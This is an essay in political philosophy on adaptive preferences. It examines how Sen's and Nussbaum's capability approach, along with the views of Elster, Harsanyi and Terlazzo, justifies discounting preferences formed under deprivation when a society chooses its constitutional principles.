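# The capabilities approach as a political standard for discounting adaptive preferences

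## What are adaptive preferences, capabilities and perfectionism?

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going and what their governments owe them. The economist Amartya Sen developed it in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has developed her own version. In *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) summarize it in two claims: that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance, and that well-being is a matter of what people can do and be. An alternative is to ask people what they want and give them as much of it as possible, but people who have long gone without something often stop wanting it, or never start. Philosophers call a preference shaped by a lack of options an adaptive preference.

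Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, illustrates the difficulty with women she met in the desert outside Mahabubnagar, then in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a case she also discusses in her book *Women and Human Development*. The women were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. They knew no other way to live, and they did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. After the programme they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now. She reports that they would not choose to go back.

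If a government had polled these women the year before, they would have ranked clean water low, if they mentioned it at all, and a government that followed the poll would have spent its money on something else. But Nussbaum met the women after the programme had reached them, so her picture of their earlier contentment is partly a reconstruction, and people who mind dirty water sometimes keep quiet about it because complaining is useless.

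### Preferences and how to count them

Nussbaum distinguishes two ways economists use the word "preference". For Paul Samuelson, a preference is simply whatever a person's action reveals. For Sen and Gary Becker, it is a psychological state that lies behind the action and, together with the person's beliefs, helps to explain it. Samuelson's sense doesn't help much with the village case, because a woman with only one source of water reveals nothing about her tastes by drinking from it. Nussbaum also points out that an observer has to interpret an action, and guess at its purpose, before saying what it revealed. The debate over adaptive preferences therefore needs the psychological sense, in which desires are one kind of preference.

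A social choice function is a rule that turns the preferences of many people into one collective decision. Majority voting is a familiar example. Another is to add up how strongly each person wants each option and pick the option with the highest total:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here u₁(x) is the strength of the first person's preference for option x, and w₁ is the weight the rule gives to that preference. On the view Nussbaum calls subjective welfarism, all existing preferences count equally and social choice should aggregate them, so every w is 1. Discounting a preference means giving it a smaller weight than the others, or none.

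In a hypothetical village, a hundred adults must choose between a well and a road. Seventy of them have never had clean water, do not miss it, and want the road. The other thirty want the well, and all hold their preferences equally strongly. If every preference counts equally, the road wins 70 to 30. If officials decide that the seventy preferences are adaptive and weight each at 0.4, the well wins 30 to 28. The outcome then depends on the chosen weight, which someone has to justify to the seventy.

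### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* first appeared in 1983. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of justice when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants. A utilitarian, for whom the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare, would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never have them. Because his exclusion caused this preference, nobody can fairly use it to justify excluding him.

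In an earlier essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster directed this criticism at every variety of utilitarianism, including the ordinal kind, which uses only how people rank the options, not how strongly they feel about them. If the problem lies in the preferences themselves, changing how they are combined does not solve it.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, notes that Elster locates the fox's problem entirely in the process that changed its preference. On his account, the change happens below the level of awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get, and whether grapes are good for foxes is irrelevant. Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that this process damages autonomy but thinks Elster fails to explain why. Colburn attributes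 the damage to covert influence. If the true explanation of a preference is one that the person is necessarily unaware of, then she has not really decided on that preference for herself.

This allows Colburn to separate adaptation from character planning, in which a person knowingly trains herself to want what is within her reach. A distinction like this is needed because much adjustment to circumstances is sensible. Elster opened his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, and with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox didn't do better than to complain.

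The fable doesn't fit the women near Mahabubnagar well, because the fox wanted the grapes before he turned against them, whereas the women had never had clean water and so had no earlier wish to give up. Sen's notion is broader and includes this kind of lifelong habituation, which Nussbaum thinks Elster's account misses. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) gives the examples of the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute and the tamed housewife. Because such people adjust their desires to what is feasible and lack the courage to desire what better-placed people confidently desire, getting the little they ask for is no great success.

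Sen's argument depends on distinguishing desiring something from valuing it. A person may value a thing and still not desire it, because she has no hope of getting it and fears disappointment. Not desiring something is therefore weak evidence of not valuing it, and the evidence is weakest for the people who have least. Sen accepts that desires are some evidence of what a person values, and that the strength of different people's desires could be compared scientifically. But he objects that the comparison would give a distorted picture of who is well off, because deprivation weakens the desires being measured.

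A third way to draw the boundary is by what the preference is for. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes in the LibreTexts chapter, counts a preference as adaptive when it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and she would probably not have formed it in good ones. Robeyns reads Nussbaum as holding a similar but less systematic view, in which people have adaptive preferences when they do not want items on Nussbaum's list of capabilities and their preferences have been deformed by injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit.

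The accounts can conflict over the same person. Suppose a man longed to be a concert pianist, found that his hands were too small, and came to think concert music tedious without noticing how it happened. Elster would call his new preference adaptive. Khader probably would not, since a man can flourish without concerts. Anyone who wants to discount adaptive preferences has to choose between these accounts, and only Khader's and Nussbaum's need a prior view of what is good for people.

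### Functionings, capabilities and the list of ten

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. In *Functionings and capabilities*, Robeyns (2014) gives being undernourished as an example of a functioning, so the term does not imply that a functioning is good.

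Sen explains the point of these terms with an example of two poor people. The first has a higher income and eats more than the second, but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that the first person does not have the higher standard of living, because what matters is the life a person manages to lead with her food and money, and people need different amounts of each to live equally well. A third person might be just as thin as the first but have a full larder and be fasting for her religion. Her functioning is as poor as his, but she has the capability to be well nourished and he does not, so a government has reason to treat his parasites and not to interfere with her fast.

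Sen has declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum has drawn one up, with ten items that she thinks every government should secure for each citizen. They are the abilities to enjoy or exercise the following:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being in good health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in matters of reproduction.
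4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind freely, with an adequate education behind it.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, and having a dignity equal to theirs.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
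9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms.

Each item should have a threshold, a minimum level that everyone must be able to reach. In Nussbaum's view, a political order that leaves anyone below a threshold is not decent, even if the national average is high. The village near Mahabubnagar fell short on the second item, whatever its women said about their lives. Arguably it also fell short on the fifth, because the women had so much to be angry about and felt no anger.

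Nussbaum also distinguishes internal from combined capabilities. An internal capability is the developed state a person needs to be ready to function, and a combined capability is that state together with suitable outside conditions. A woman who can read, argue and weigh up candidates but cannot legally vote has the internal capability for politics but not the combined one. A woman whose upbringing has taught her that politics is not for women may have the vote and still lack the internal capability. Nussbaum holds that governments must secure combined capabilities, so giving the second woman the vote would not be enough.

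### Paternalism and perfectionism

Lists like this are accused of both paternalism and perfectionism, which are easy to confuse. Paternalism is interfering with or overriding a person's choice for her own good. Perfectionism is a view about value. According to *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word has several meanings, but perfectionist writers generally start from an objective account of the good and build their ethics or politics on it. *Perfectionism* (2022), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, describes political perfectionism as the view that governments are permitted, or even required, to favour good ways of living over worthless or bad ones.

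A policy can be paternalistic, perfectionist or both. If officials padlock a contaminated well to protect villagers' health, they act paternalistically, because they block the villagers' choice for the villagers' own good. They take no stand on which way of life is best, since people have reason to avoid cholera however they live. If the officials pay for a village theatre because they think a life with art in it is better than one without, they act on perfectionist grounds. They override nobody's choice, because the villagers are free to stay at home. Making attendance compulsory for the villagers' own improvement would be both paternalistic and perfectionist.

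Perfectionism does not have to be hostile to freedom. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) observes that the view's political direction depends largely on which states its supporters consider good, and that a version that includes autonomy or self-direction among them favours liberty.

Nussbaum's list is open to both charges. She acknowledges in the 2001 article that it includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves, and some that many women do not pursue today. She first replies that the political goal is capability, not functioning, so each woman is free to turn down what the government makes available. She concedes that this avoids the problem only "to some extent", because the list relies on a demanding idea of choice and critical reasoning that does not match how many people reason. As for perfectionism, she presents the list as a political conception in John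 Rawls's sense, which people with different religions and philosophies could all accept. Robeyns nonetheless calls Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences perfectionist.

Nussbaum reports a blunt objection that critics make to feminists: "Who are they to tell real women what is good for them"? The later satisfaction of the women near Mahabubnagar does not quite answer this objection, because the programme that improved their village also changed the standards by which they judged it. A critic who suspects brainwashing will expect brainwashed people to be pleased. If neither the women's earlier contentment nor their later approval can settle the question, a society would need some other justification for setting aside what people say they want.

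## Why not judge people's well-being by what they prefer?

Nussbaum looks for that justification between two extremes. One is subjective welfarism, which counts every existing preference equally. The other, which she calls platonism, holds that what is good and just does not depend on what anyone wants, and that people's wants are such unreliable evidence of it that political thinking can ignore them.

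She thinks subjective welfarism and platonism are each partly right. A subjective welfarist respects people as they are and gives no official the authority to dismiss a villager's view of her own life. A platonist recognizes that oppression can corrupt or suppress what people want, and that a person shouldn't lose her claim to justice because she has stopped being angry. But both go wrong in the hypothetical village that must choose between a well and a road. The subjective welfarist builds the road because seventy people who are used to dirty water prefer the road. The platonist digs the well without asking anybody, so he doesn't learn that the women are afraid to walk to the place he chose.

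*Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) uses "welfarism" for a wider family of views, on which the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities of the people in it. Utility can mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices reveal. A welfarist doesn't have to add up utilities, and could instead go by the utility of the worst-off person. Subjective welfarism is a form of welfarism that accepts people's preferences as they are. An obvious repair is to remain a welfarist but count only some preferences.

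### Two attempts to clean up preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from his informed preferences, which are the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and medicine A would work best, but he asks for B because he wrongly believes it is better. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks welfare economics and ethics should define a person's utility by informed preferences, which he called "true" preferences in earlier work, because actual preferences can be badly mistaken. He also sets aside spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

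His other restriction is moral. In an earlier essay, which Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the calculation. He argued that utilitarian ethics makes everyone a member of one moral community, but that the hostile part of a person's character does not belong to it. Nussbaum objects that he did not get this idea from anyone's preferences. Harsanyi excludes the sadist's preference because of its content, since a sadist may know all the facts, reason carefully and still enjoy cruelty.

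Sen shows that giving a pleasure less weight because of its source is enough to depart from welfarism, which considers only how much pleasure there is. He quotes Rawls's complaint that a utilitarian must count the pleasure some people take in others' lack of liberty. Rawls holds that such pleasure is wrong in itself, but Sen thinks this principle is stronger than the argument needs. It would be enough to ignore the pleasure, or to give it some weight but less than an equally intense pleasure in food or work.

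The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to filter desires without any such moral restriction. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the likely consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Brandt described this as value-free reflection, in which the person considers the facts and nobody sways her with prestige, praise or reward. Nussbaum doubts that it is value-free. Shutting out the influence of authority already favours people who form their desires independently, and a woman who believes that a good daughter-in-law lets her elders guide her wishes would have no reason to accept the test.

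Harsanyi has a different objection to Brandt's test, which counts a drug addict's craving as rational if it survives any amount of vivid reflection. The craving may survive even if the addict concludes, after careful thought, that he would be much better off without the drug. Harsanyi finds it unacceptable to call such a craving rational, because he thinks the addict's considered judgement should settle the matter. Lifelong habituation raises the same difficulty, since forty years of deference may be as hard to shift as an addiction.

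The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of Brandt's test, under which a desire is rational if it survives therapy. On the "democratic" reading, surviving for any reason makes a desire rational, so stubborn deference would pass. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives because it was already rational. This would exclude deference, but it requires an account of rational desire that is independent of the therapy.

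### What a defender of informed preferences can say

Harsanyi has a fair answer about the sadist. He evaluates a person's choices by two standards: the person's own real interests, which informed preferences define, and the interests of other people that morality protects. The second standard is his reason for excluding malicious preferences. He can therefore accept that an evening of cruelty went well for the sadist and still refuse to count it in social decisions. In the later paper he excludes all external preferences, roughly those about how other people's lives should go, from social utility, and a defender could say that this stops anyone's interests from counting twice. Nussbaum's criticism works against anyone who thinks that adding up preferences involves no moral assumptions, but it does not count against the claim that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew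 the facts.

The women near Mahabubnagar seem to support that claim. They wanted clean water once they learned that their water and surroundings were unhealthy, so perhaps they had an informed preference for it all along. A government could even have inferred this beforehand from a rule that Harsanyi proposes. If most knowledgeable people value a benefit highly and one person shows no interest in it, we can reasonably assume that she would value it too if better informed, unless something special about her would prevent her from enjoying it. An official who followed this rule could have ordered the well without consulting a list of central capabilities.

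Harsanyi comes close to having a list of his own. He thinks human beings share much the same basic desires, including good health, physical and economic security, control over their own lives, love and friendship, suitable work, knowledge, and beauty in nature and art. Most of these are also on Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. But Harsanyi thinks they are good for us because we desire them, given our common nature and needs. On his view, friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy each other's company, even if they understood that others could be useful when they needed help.

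Harsanyi also asks how anyone could argue that a person's interests differ from what that person would want. In his example, Peter could become either a good mathematician or a good historian, and he chooses history. A friend might show Peter that he has overestimated his ability or his chance of getting a job. But if the friend says that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, and Peter has no desire to choose his career by that standard, Harsanyi cannot see what further argument the friend could offer. Nussbaum must answer the same challenge to defend her list of capabilities.

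The informed-preference view has more trouble with upbringing. Harsanyi attributes differences between people's informed preferences to their innate drives, life experiences and social influences, which he says may sometimes differ greatly. A woman may know exactly what dirty water does to her and still believe that her health matters less than her husband's. More information may not change her mind, because she may not have made any factual mistake. Harsanyi could classify her preference as spurious, along with compulsions and self-deception. But he would then have to distinguish an upbringing that distorts people's preferences from one that merely forms them, and it is hard to see how he could do that without some view of how people ought to regard themselves.

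A related difficulty arises when education changes what a person cares about. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that the man has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate and none for caviar with an untrained one. This works well enough for caviar. But a woman with no interest in political life might come to value it after several years of schooling, and the schooling might have changed what she cares about as well as what she knows. If so, she has an informed preference for politics with the schooling and none without it. That doesn't explain why the educated woman's preferences should decide whether she gets the schooling.

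### Three arguments for leaving welfarism

Nussbaum thinks further repairs to welfarism will not help, and she gives three arguments for giving it up. Her argument from appropriate procedure is that society should make its choices under conditions that are fair to everyone taking part. People who fear their landlords or husbands do not state their preferences on equal terms with others. Rawls's original position, in which people choose rules for their society without knowing who in it they will be, is the best-known procedure of this type. Harsanyi and Brandt also moved in this direction by asking what people would want under better conditions. But if those conditions include equality and freedom from intimidation, the designer of the procedure has decided how people should relate to one another before counting any preferences. The argument also does not establish which procedure to use.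 Sen is unpersuaded by the original position because he finds it very unclear what people in it would choose.

The argument from adaptation is the one Sen did most to develop. As Nussbaum (2003) summarizes it in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, his point is that a development policy guided by utility is biased in favour of the status quo, because utility ignores how people's preferences have adjusted to it. Nussbaum opens the chapter on adaptive preferences in *Women and Human Development* with a passage about a doctor who was upset by how unsanitary the women's quarters were and assumed that this caused the women constant pain. The narrator says that he was wrong, because people with low self-regard do not see neglect as unjust and so are not hurt by it.

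In *The Standard of Living*, Sen distinguishes utility as the thing that makes a life go well from utility as a way of measuring how valuable other things are. He imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his life. Sen does not believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy, so happiness cannot be the only thing of value. It is also not a good measure of other values, because someone can consistently say that he still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it. A researcher who recorded only his happiness would miss the loss.

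Choices are not a reliable measure of well-being either. People choose things for the sake of a football team or a great-aunt, so a choice may reveal little about how well the chooser's own life is going. And each person makes only her own choices, which gives an observer no direct way to compare her well-being with anyone else's. Sen accepts that happiness is one of the things that make a life go well, but he objects to using happiness, desire or choice as the whole standard, especially for people who have had to get used to very little. In a 1944 survey in Bengal, for example, widows complained of ill health less than widowers did.

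A welfarist could accept all of this and ask for a better measure, such as what people would prefer if they had not adapted. Nussbaum's argument from intrinsic worth is meant to rule that out. She holds that some things matter for political purposes whether or not anyone wants them. Sen's texts support her. He thinks a person whose life is full of deprivation cannot have a high standard of living, however satisfied she is. A woman who lacks nourishment therefore lacks something important whether or not she complains. In the 1979 lecture, Sen notes that anyone who considers whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed, as well as her pleasures and desires, has already departed from welfarism.

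His main example in that lecture concerns a disabled man who gets half as much utility as another man from any given income. Some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, and the two men's utilities from an income of y are

disabled man: √y  other man: 2√y

A utilitarian, who wants the largest total utility, gives the disabled man 20 and the other man 80, because at that point an extra unit of income would add the same amount to either man's utility. The disabled man, who was already worse off, also gets less income. A rule that puts the worst-off person first gives him 80 and the other man 20, which leaves both with a utility of about 8.9.

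The rule that favours the worst-off stops compensating the disabled man if he is happy enough for other reasons. Sen imagines that he has a jolly disposition or expects a reward in the afterlife. Suppose this adds 7.1 to his utility whatever his income is. The rule now divides the income 50–50, since both men then have a utility of about 14.1, and he gets nothing extra for his disability even though he is just as unable to get about. The utilitarian rule still gives him 20. Sen concludes that these rules leave out "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move around or to meet one's nutritional needs.

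This example is a stronger objection to judging well-being by happiness than to judging it by preference. A cheerful man may still want a wheelchair very much, and Harsanyi would count that desire. To challenge Harsanyi's view, Sen would need a man who fully understands what a wheelchair would do for him and still does not want one. Many people would then feel less sure that society is failing him by not supplying it, though they might still want him to have the option. So the example leaves open whether mobility is good for people because they want it, as Harsanyi thinks, or whether they want it because it is good. Sen takes the second view of valuable things in general. He thinks that "I desire it because I value it" makes sense, and that "I value it because I desire it" would rarely explain anything.

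Harsanyi would reply that people learn what is good from their own or other people's experience of how it meets their needs and desires. Neither side can prove its case from examples like these, because in most of them the valuable thing is also something nearly everyone wants. The two views have different implications for the woman who knows the facts and puts her own health last. Sen and Nussbaum can say that her lack of clean water is a deprivation in itself, whereas Harsanyi must first find some fault in her preference.

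### The child who wanted to fly

If adaptation is a reason to distrust some preferences, we need a way to tell which ones. Nussbaum thinks that Elster's test, which looks for an unconscious reaction to frustration, rules out too many. A small child may want to fly like a bird, then stop wanting to, usually without deciding anything, and be better off for it. Another child dreams of being a great opera singer, turns out to have an ordinary voice, and ends up with more modest ambitions. Nobody supposes that these people's adult preferences are unfit to guide policy, or that society owes them what they first wanted.

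Elster could answer some of these cases. The fox belittles the grapes, whereas the failed singer may still think that singing opera is wonderful. And a child may stop wishing to fly because she becomes interested in something else, not because she is frustrated. But probably not all healthy adjustments fit these descriptions. Many people lose interest in a career after failing at it, without noticing why, and live contentedly afterwards. To apply the test, a government would also have to know how each villager's wishes had changed without her noticing.

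Nussbaum argues that losing the desire to fly differs from losing the desire for clean water because people need clean water for a decent life and don't need to fly. We therefore need a theory of which goods are central to tell harmless adaptations from those that should worry a government. In her 2001 article, she says that anyone who defends a universal standard must hold that some objects of desire are more central than others for political purposes, and would be wise to add that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy.

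*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), an article about young people who had rejected higher education, recommends another way of sorting the cases, by whether people have adapted their means of achieving well-being or the ends. A school-leaver who gives up on university and trains as a mechanic may have found a different route to skilled and satisfying work, whereas one who has stopped hoping for satisfying work has lowered the end itself. This distinction is useful, and it doesn't depend on knowing what happened unconsciously. But to apply it, someone has to say what the ends of well-being are, which again requires a theory of goods, though perhaps a less definite one than Nussbaum's list.

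Nussbaum's solution weakens the argument from adaptation. If we need a theory of central goods to pick out the harmful adaptations, then those adaptations cannot be an independent reason to accept the theory. The women's history can explain why their silence was poor evidence that they were well off, but the judgement that clean water is so important needs a separate justification.

### Where Sen stops

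Sen has declined to supply a definite theory of this sort. In the 1979 lecture he says that the relative importance of different basic capabilities depends on the nature of the society, and he offers their equality as only a partial guide to one part of morality. Nussbaum accepts his case against utility but thinks it doesn't take him very far towards a theory of justice. Besides leaving the list open, he sets no threshold below which a society fails its citizens. His comparisons can show that one country does better than another on health or schooling, but not how much of either a just society would guarantee. He also doesn't say how far equality of capability should be a goal, or how to combine it with other political values.

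Nussbaum also thinks that "freedom" is too vague, because some freedoms are trivial, some are bad and some limit others. For example, a landlord's freedom to use a village's only spring as he likes may leave the women who live there without clean water. Sen can say that a government should not take the women's contentment as proof that they are doing well. Nussbaum also wants to be able to say that the women are entitled to the water and that the landlord is not entitled to withhold it.

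## What does the capabilities list do to an adaptive preference?

Nussbaum uses her list to decide which preferences a society should leave out when it chooses its basic principles. "A habituated preference not to have one of the items on the list", she writes in the chapter on adaptive preferences in *Women and Human Development*, "will not count in the social choice function", whereas "an equally habituated preference to have such things will count". Her examples of such things are political liberties, literacy and equal rights. She does not propose partial weights, so an excluded preference has no influence.

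The rule treats equally unreflective people differently. Suppose two women have never thought much about whether girls should go to school. One grew up in a village where girls did not go, and has always assumed that reading is for men. The other grew up in a town where every girl went, and has always assumed that they should. If their country is deciding whether its constitution should guarantee schooling for girls, Nussbaum would count the townswoman's preference and ignore the villager's.

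### Why Nussbaum looks at what a preference is for

A formal test judges a preference by how someone came to have it, or by whether it survives reflection, regardless of its content. Elster and Brandt both proposed tests of this type. Nussbaum says that she instead uses substantive devices, which judge a preference by its content, and that this seems necessary. She had already found that Elster's test would discredit the preference of a child who stops wanting to fly. Formal tests also have difficulty with the two women, because if habit discredits the villager's preference, it discredits the townswoman's too.

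Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on the guarantee, 400 for and 600 against, and that 350 of those in favour and 550 of those against vote from habit. If every vote counts, the guarantee loses. If officials discard every habitual vote, they disenfranchise nine-tenths of the electorate and get a tie of 50 to 50. Under Nussbaum's rule, they discard only the 550 habitual votes against the guarantee, and it wins by 400 to 50. A formal test thorough enough to remove the villagers' deference would also remove much of the support for freedom in countries that have long been free, where many people have never examined why they want it.

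The disadvantage of the substantive test is that winning a vote with adaptive preferences excluded cannot show that the list is right. If Nussbaum had listed owning a horse as a central capability, and officials ignored the preferences of everyone used to doing without one, that item would probably win too. She therefore has to justify each item before the vote.

### Four cases, one of them unsettled

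Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, points out that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of what makes a preference adaptive. She relies on examples, such as women who accept that they are owed less schooling, work and health care than men. In all these examples someone has unjustly gone without something. This suggests that the origin of a preference matters to Nussbaum as well as its content, which gives four cases:

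| | Formed without access to the item | Formed with access to the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference to have it** | Counts. A woman who never went to school wants schooling guaranteed. | Counts. A woman who went to school assumes that girls should go. |
| **Preference not to have it** | Does not count. A woman who never went to school assumes that girls don't need it. | Nussbaum does not say. A woman who went to school believes it is wrong for girls to go. |

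Nussbaum's wording settles three of the cases. She counts even habituated preferences for an item, whether or not the person has ever had it. She excludes habituated preferences against an item, and all her examples of these come from deprivation. But Terlazzo, whose own family and community expected girls to attend school, asks whether she would have an adaptive preference if she believed it was morally wrong for women to attend. Nussbaum does not explicitly answer this question.

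Both answers have some support. Nussbaum calls preferences that conflict with her list "corrupt and mistaken", which suggests that content alone might be enough to exclude them. But that would be hard to reconcile with her claim that the list is political and takes no side between views of the good life. If Nussbaum instead counts the educated woman's preference because that woman had every opportunity, she treats two people with the same opinion of girls' schooling differently, and ignores the opinion of the one who was deprived. Terlazzo objects to both answers.

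The omission matters more as more citizens gain the capabilities on the list. In the imaginary vote, the guarantee won whether or not the 50 reflective opponents counted. Suppose a generation later all 1,000 citizens have been to school, and 550 of them have come to oppose the guarantee. The guarantee loses 550 to 450 if their preferences count and wins 450 to 0 if they don't. In a country that had secured every item on the list for everyone, any preference against an item would be of the type Nussbaum doesn't discuss.

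Preferences about other people also complicate the standard. Nussbaum notes in the 2001 article that many people over the ages have preferred not to grant women many of the functions on her list. Some of these people were literate fathers who kept their daughters out of school. If access decided which preferences count, such a father's vote against girls' schooling would count, but the same vote from his daughter, who learned it from him, would not. Nussbaum can hardly want that. She could exclude his preference by discounting anyone's wish to keep other people below a threshold, much as Harsanyi excludes malice. But that is a moral judgement about what the father wants and has nothing to do with adaptation.

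It is also hard to tell who has had access. For Nussbaum, access to education takes more than an open school. In a passage that Terlazzo quotes, she warns that persistent inequality may have created "emotional barriers to full participation", and that we should check for these before concluding that people have a capability they don't use. A woman whose teachers ignored the girls for eight years may therefore belong in the left-hand column of the table. Terlazzo argues that many of Nussbaum's capabilities also require a person to see the value of the thing in question. Someone raised to think only of her own interests, for example, is not really able to care about others, however many people she meets. If every item on the list worked like this, nobody could reject one after having full access to it, and the unsettled case would never arise.

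### What the rule does not cover

Nussbaum's rule applies to the choice of basic constitutional principles, because she offers the list as the moral basis of "central constitutional guarantees". It gives officials no reason to ignore what villagers say about a bus route, and it does not concern how people run their own lives. The rule would affect a woman who never votes only if she wanted the constitution not to guarantee the vote.

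This limit is easy to overlook because, as Terlazzo notes, both academics and practitioners have used Nussbaum's work to inform development practice. An aid worker choosing between a well and a sewing workshop isn't drafting a constitution, so she can't cite the rule to justify disregarding what people tell her. The limit also creates a loophole. A constitution may guarantee an adequate education but let the legislature decide how many years that takes. If the legislature counts all preferences equally, the villagers who think girls don't need school could reduce the number to three.

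The rule also concerns rejecting an item, not ranking it below something else when money is short. Terlazzo distinguishes trading one good for another, as a person does when she fasts for her religion, from denying that one of them is a good at all. In the hypothetical village where seventy of the hundred adults preferred a road to a well, the seventy may have thought clean water worth having but less urgent than getting to market. If so, Nussbaum's rule provides no reason to discount their votes, because it would apply only if they opposed guaranteeing clean water.

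Many of the people whose cases motivated the argument from adaptation therefore fall outside the rule as she words it. As far as we know, the women near Mahabubnagar didn't oppose clean water but simply didn't ask for it. Ignoring every preference against clean water would have changed the results of a poll in their village very little, and it would not have created any demand for clean water. Similarly, a woman who puts her husband's health before her own would presumably be glad to be well.

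On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, such preferences can still be adaptive. A woman who cannot imagine a life without beatings may think something is wrong with them, but she does not give her own safety the importance it deserves. Nussbaum can help her by holding that she is entitled to safety whether or not she asks for it. It is mainly this entitlement that supports her claim to safety. The discounting rule only keeps habitual preferences, her own or other people's, from overriding it.

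### What desire is still for

Nussbaum relies on what people want, partly as evidence that her list is sound, even though her theory may resemble the platonism she rejects by giving people things they never asked for. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* describes her justification as primarily an argument that the capabilities are substantive goods, with ancillary support from a version of Kantian proceduralism. The procedure considers what people would want under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and not being afraid of anyone. If their desires match the list, Nussbaum has more reason to trust it, and if they kept rejecting an item, she would have reason to reconsider it. This evidence has limited force because her choice of conditions depends on values. Brandt's choice did too, although he, unlike Nussbaum, claimed that it didn't.

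Nussbaum also treats desire as a sign of whether a constitution based on the list would be stable. A government could protect capabilities that its citizens never came to want, but it would have to keep overriding their wishes. If people who grow up with schools and free speech come to want both, the government can rely on their support. An unexamined, habitual attachment to free speech may last as long as a carefully argued one, which helps to explain why she counts habituated preferences in favour of the items on the list.

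Stability does not explain why Nussbaum ignores habituated preferences against the guarantees. Six hundred people who are used to keeping girls at home can undermine a guarantee of schooling, however they came by their views. Stability supports Nussbaum's unequal treatment of support and opposition only if opposition tends to fade once people live with the guarantees, while support tends to last.

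Finally, Nussbaum thinks that what people want deserves respect because they are the ones who want it. A platonist could ignore the villager's opinion of schooling altogether once he was sure it was wrong. On Nussbaum's view, a government that leaves this opinion out of its choice of principles still owes the villager an explanation and should leave her free to decline what it offers. Terlazzo doubts that the explanation and the freedom to decline show enough respect.

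Johnson (2014), in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?*, recommends that Nussbaum stop relying on the endorsement she anticipates. He thinks the value of the capabilities justifies the list, and that governments should implement it with pragmatic restraint and respect for how much critics' traditions matter to them. His proposal would protect the list from any discovery about what people want, but it would weaken what Nussbaum can say to a villager who doubts that schooling is good for girls. At present she can point to women with a similar upbringing who went to school and were glad of it. On Johnson's view, their gladness might still persuade the villager, but the list's justification would not depend on it.

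### Do people ever want to go back?

Nussbaum claims that people who lack a central capability often come to want it once they have it, and that people who have one seldom want to give it up. The women near Mahabubnagar would not choose to return to their old conditions, and she thinks the same is true of people who learn to read or gain political rights. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who has experienced both.

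The pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because habituation would produce much of it. If people grow attached to whatever they have, women who have got used to clean water will want to keep it, just as they were once content without it. People also cling to things that nobody would put on a list of central capabilities. For example, husbands who control their wives' earnings rarely want to give up that power.

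A better comparison would be with people who gained a capability and then lost it, such as women whose new government took away their right to work. If they were content again after ten years, habituation would be a sufficient explanation. If most still wanted the right back, Nussbaum's claim would have much stronger support.

Some women do seem to go back to traditional ways. A graduate may start wearing the veil that her mother gave up, or a lawyer may leave her job to keep house. Nussbaum replies that such women have changed how they function but kept their capabilities as citizens. The graduate can still take off the veil, and the lawyer can still look for another job, so neither is a counterexample to a claim about capabilities.

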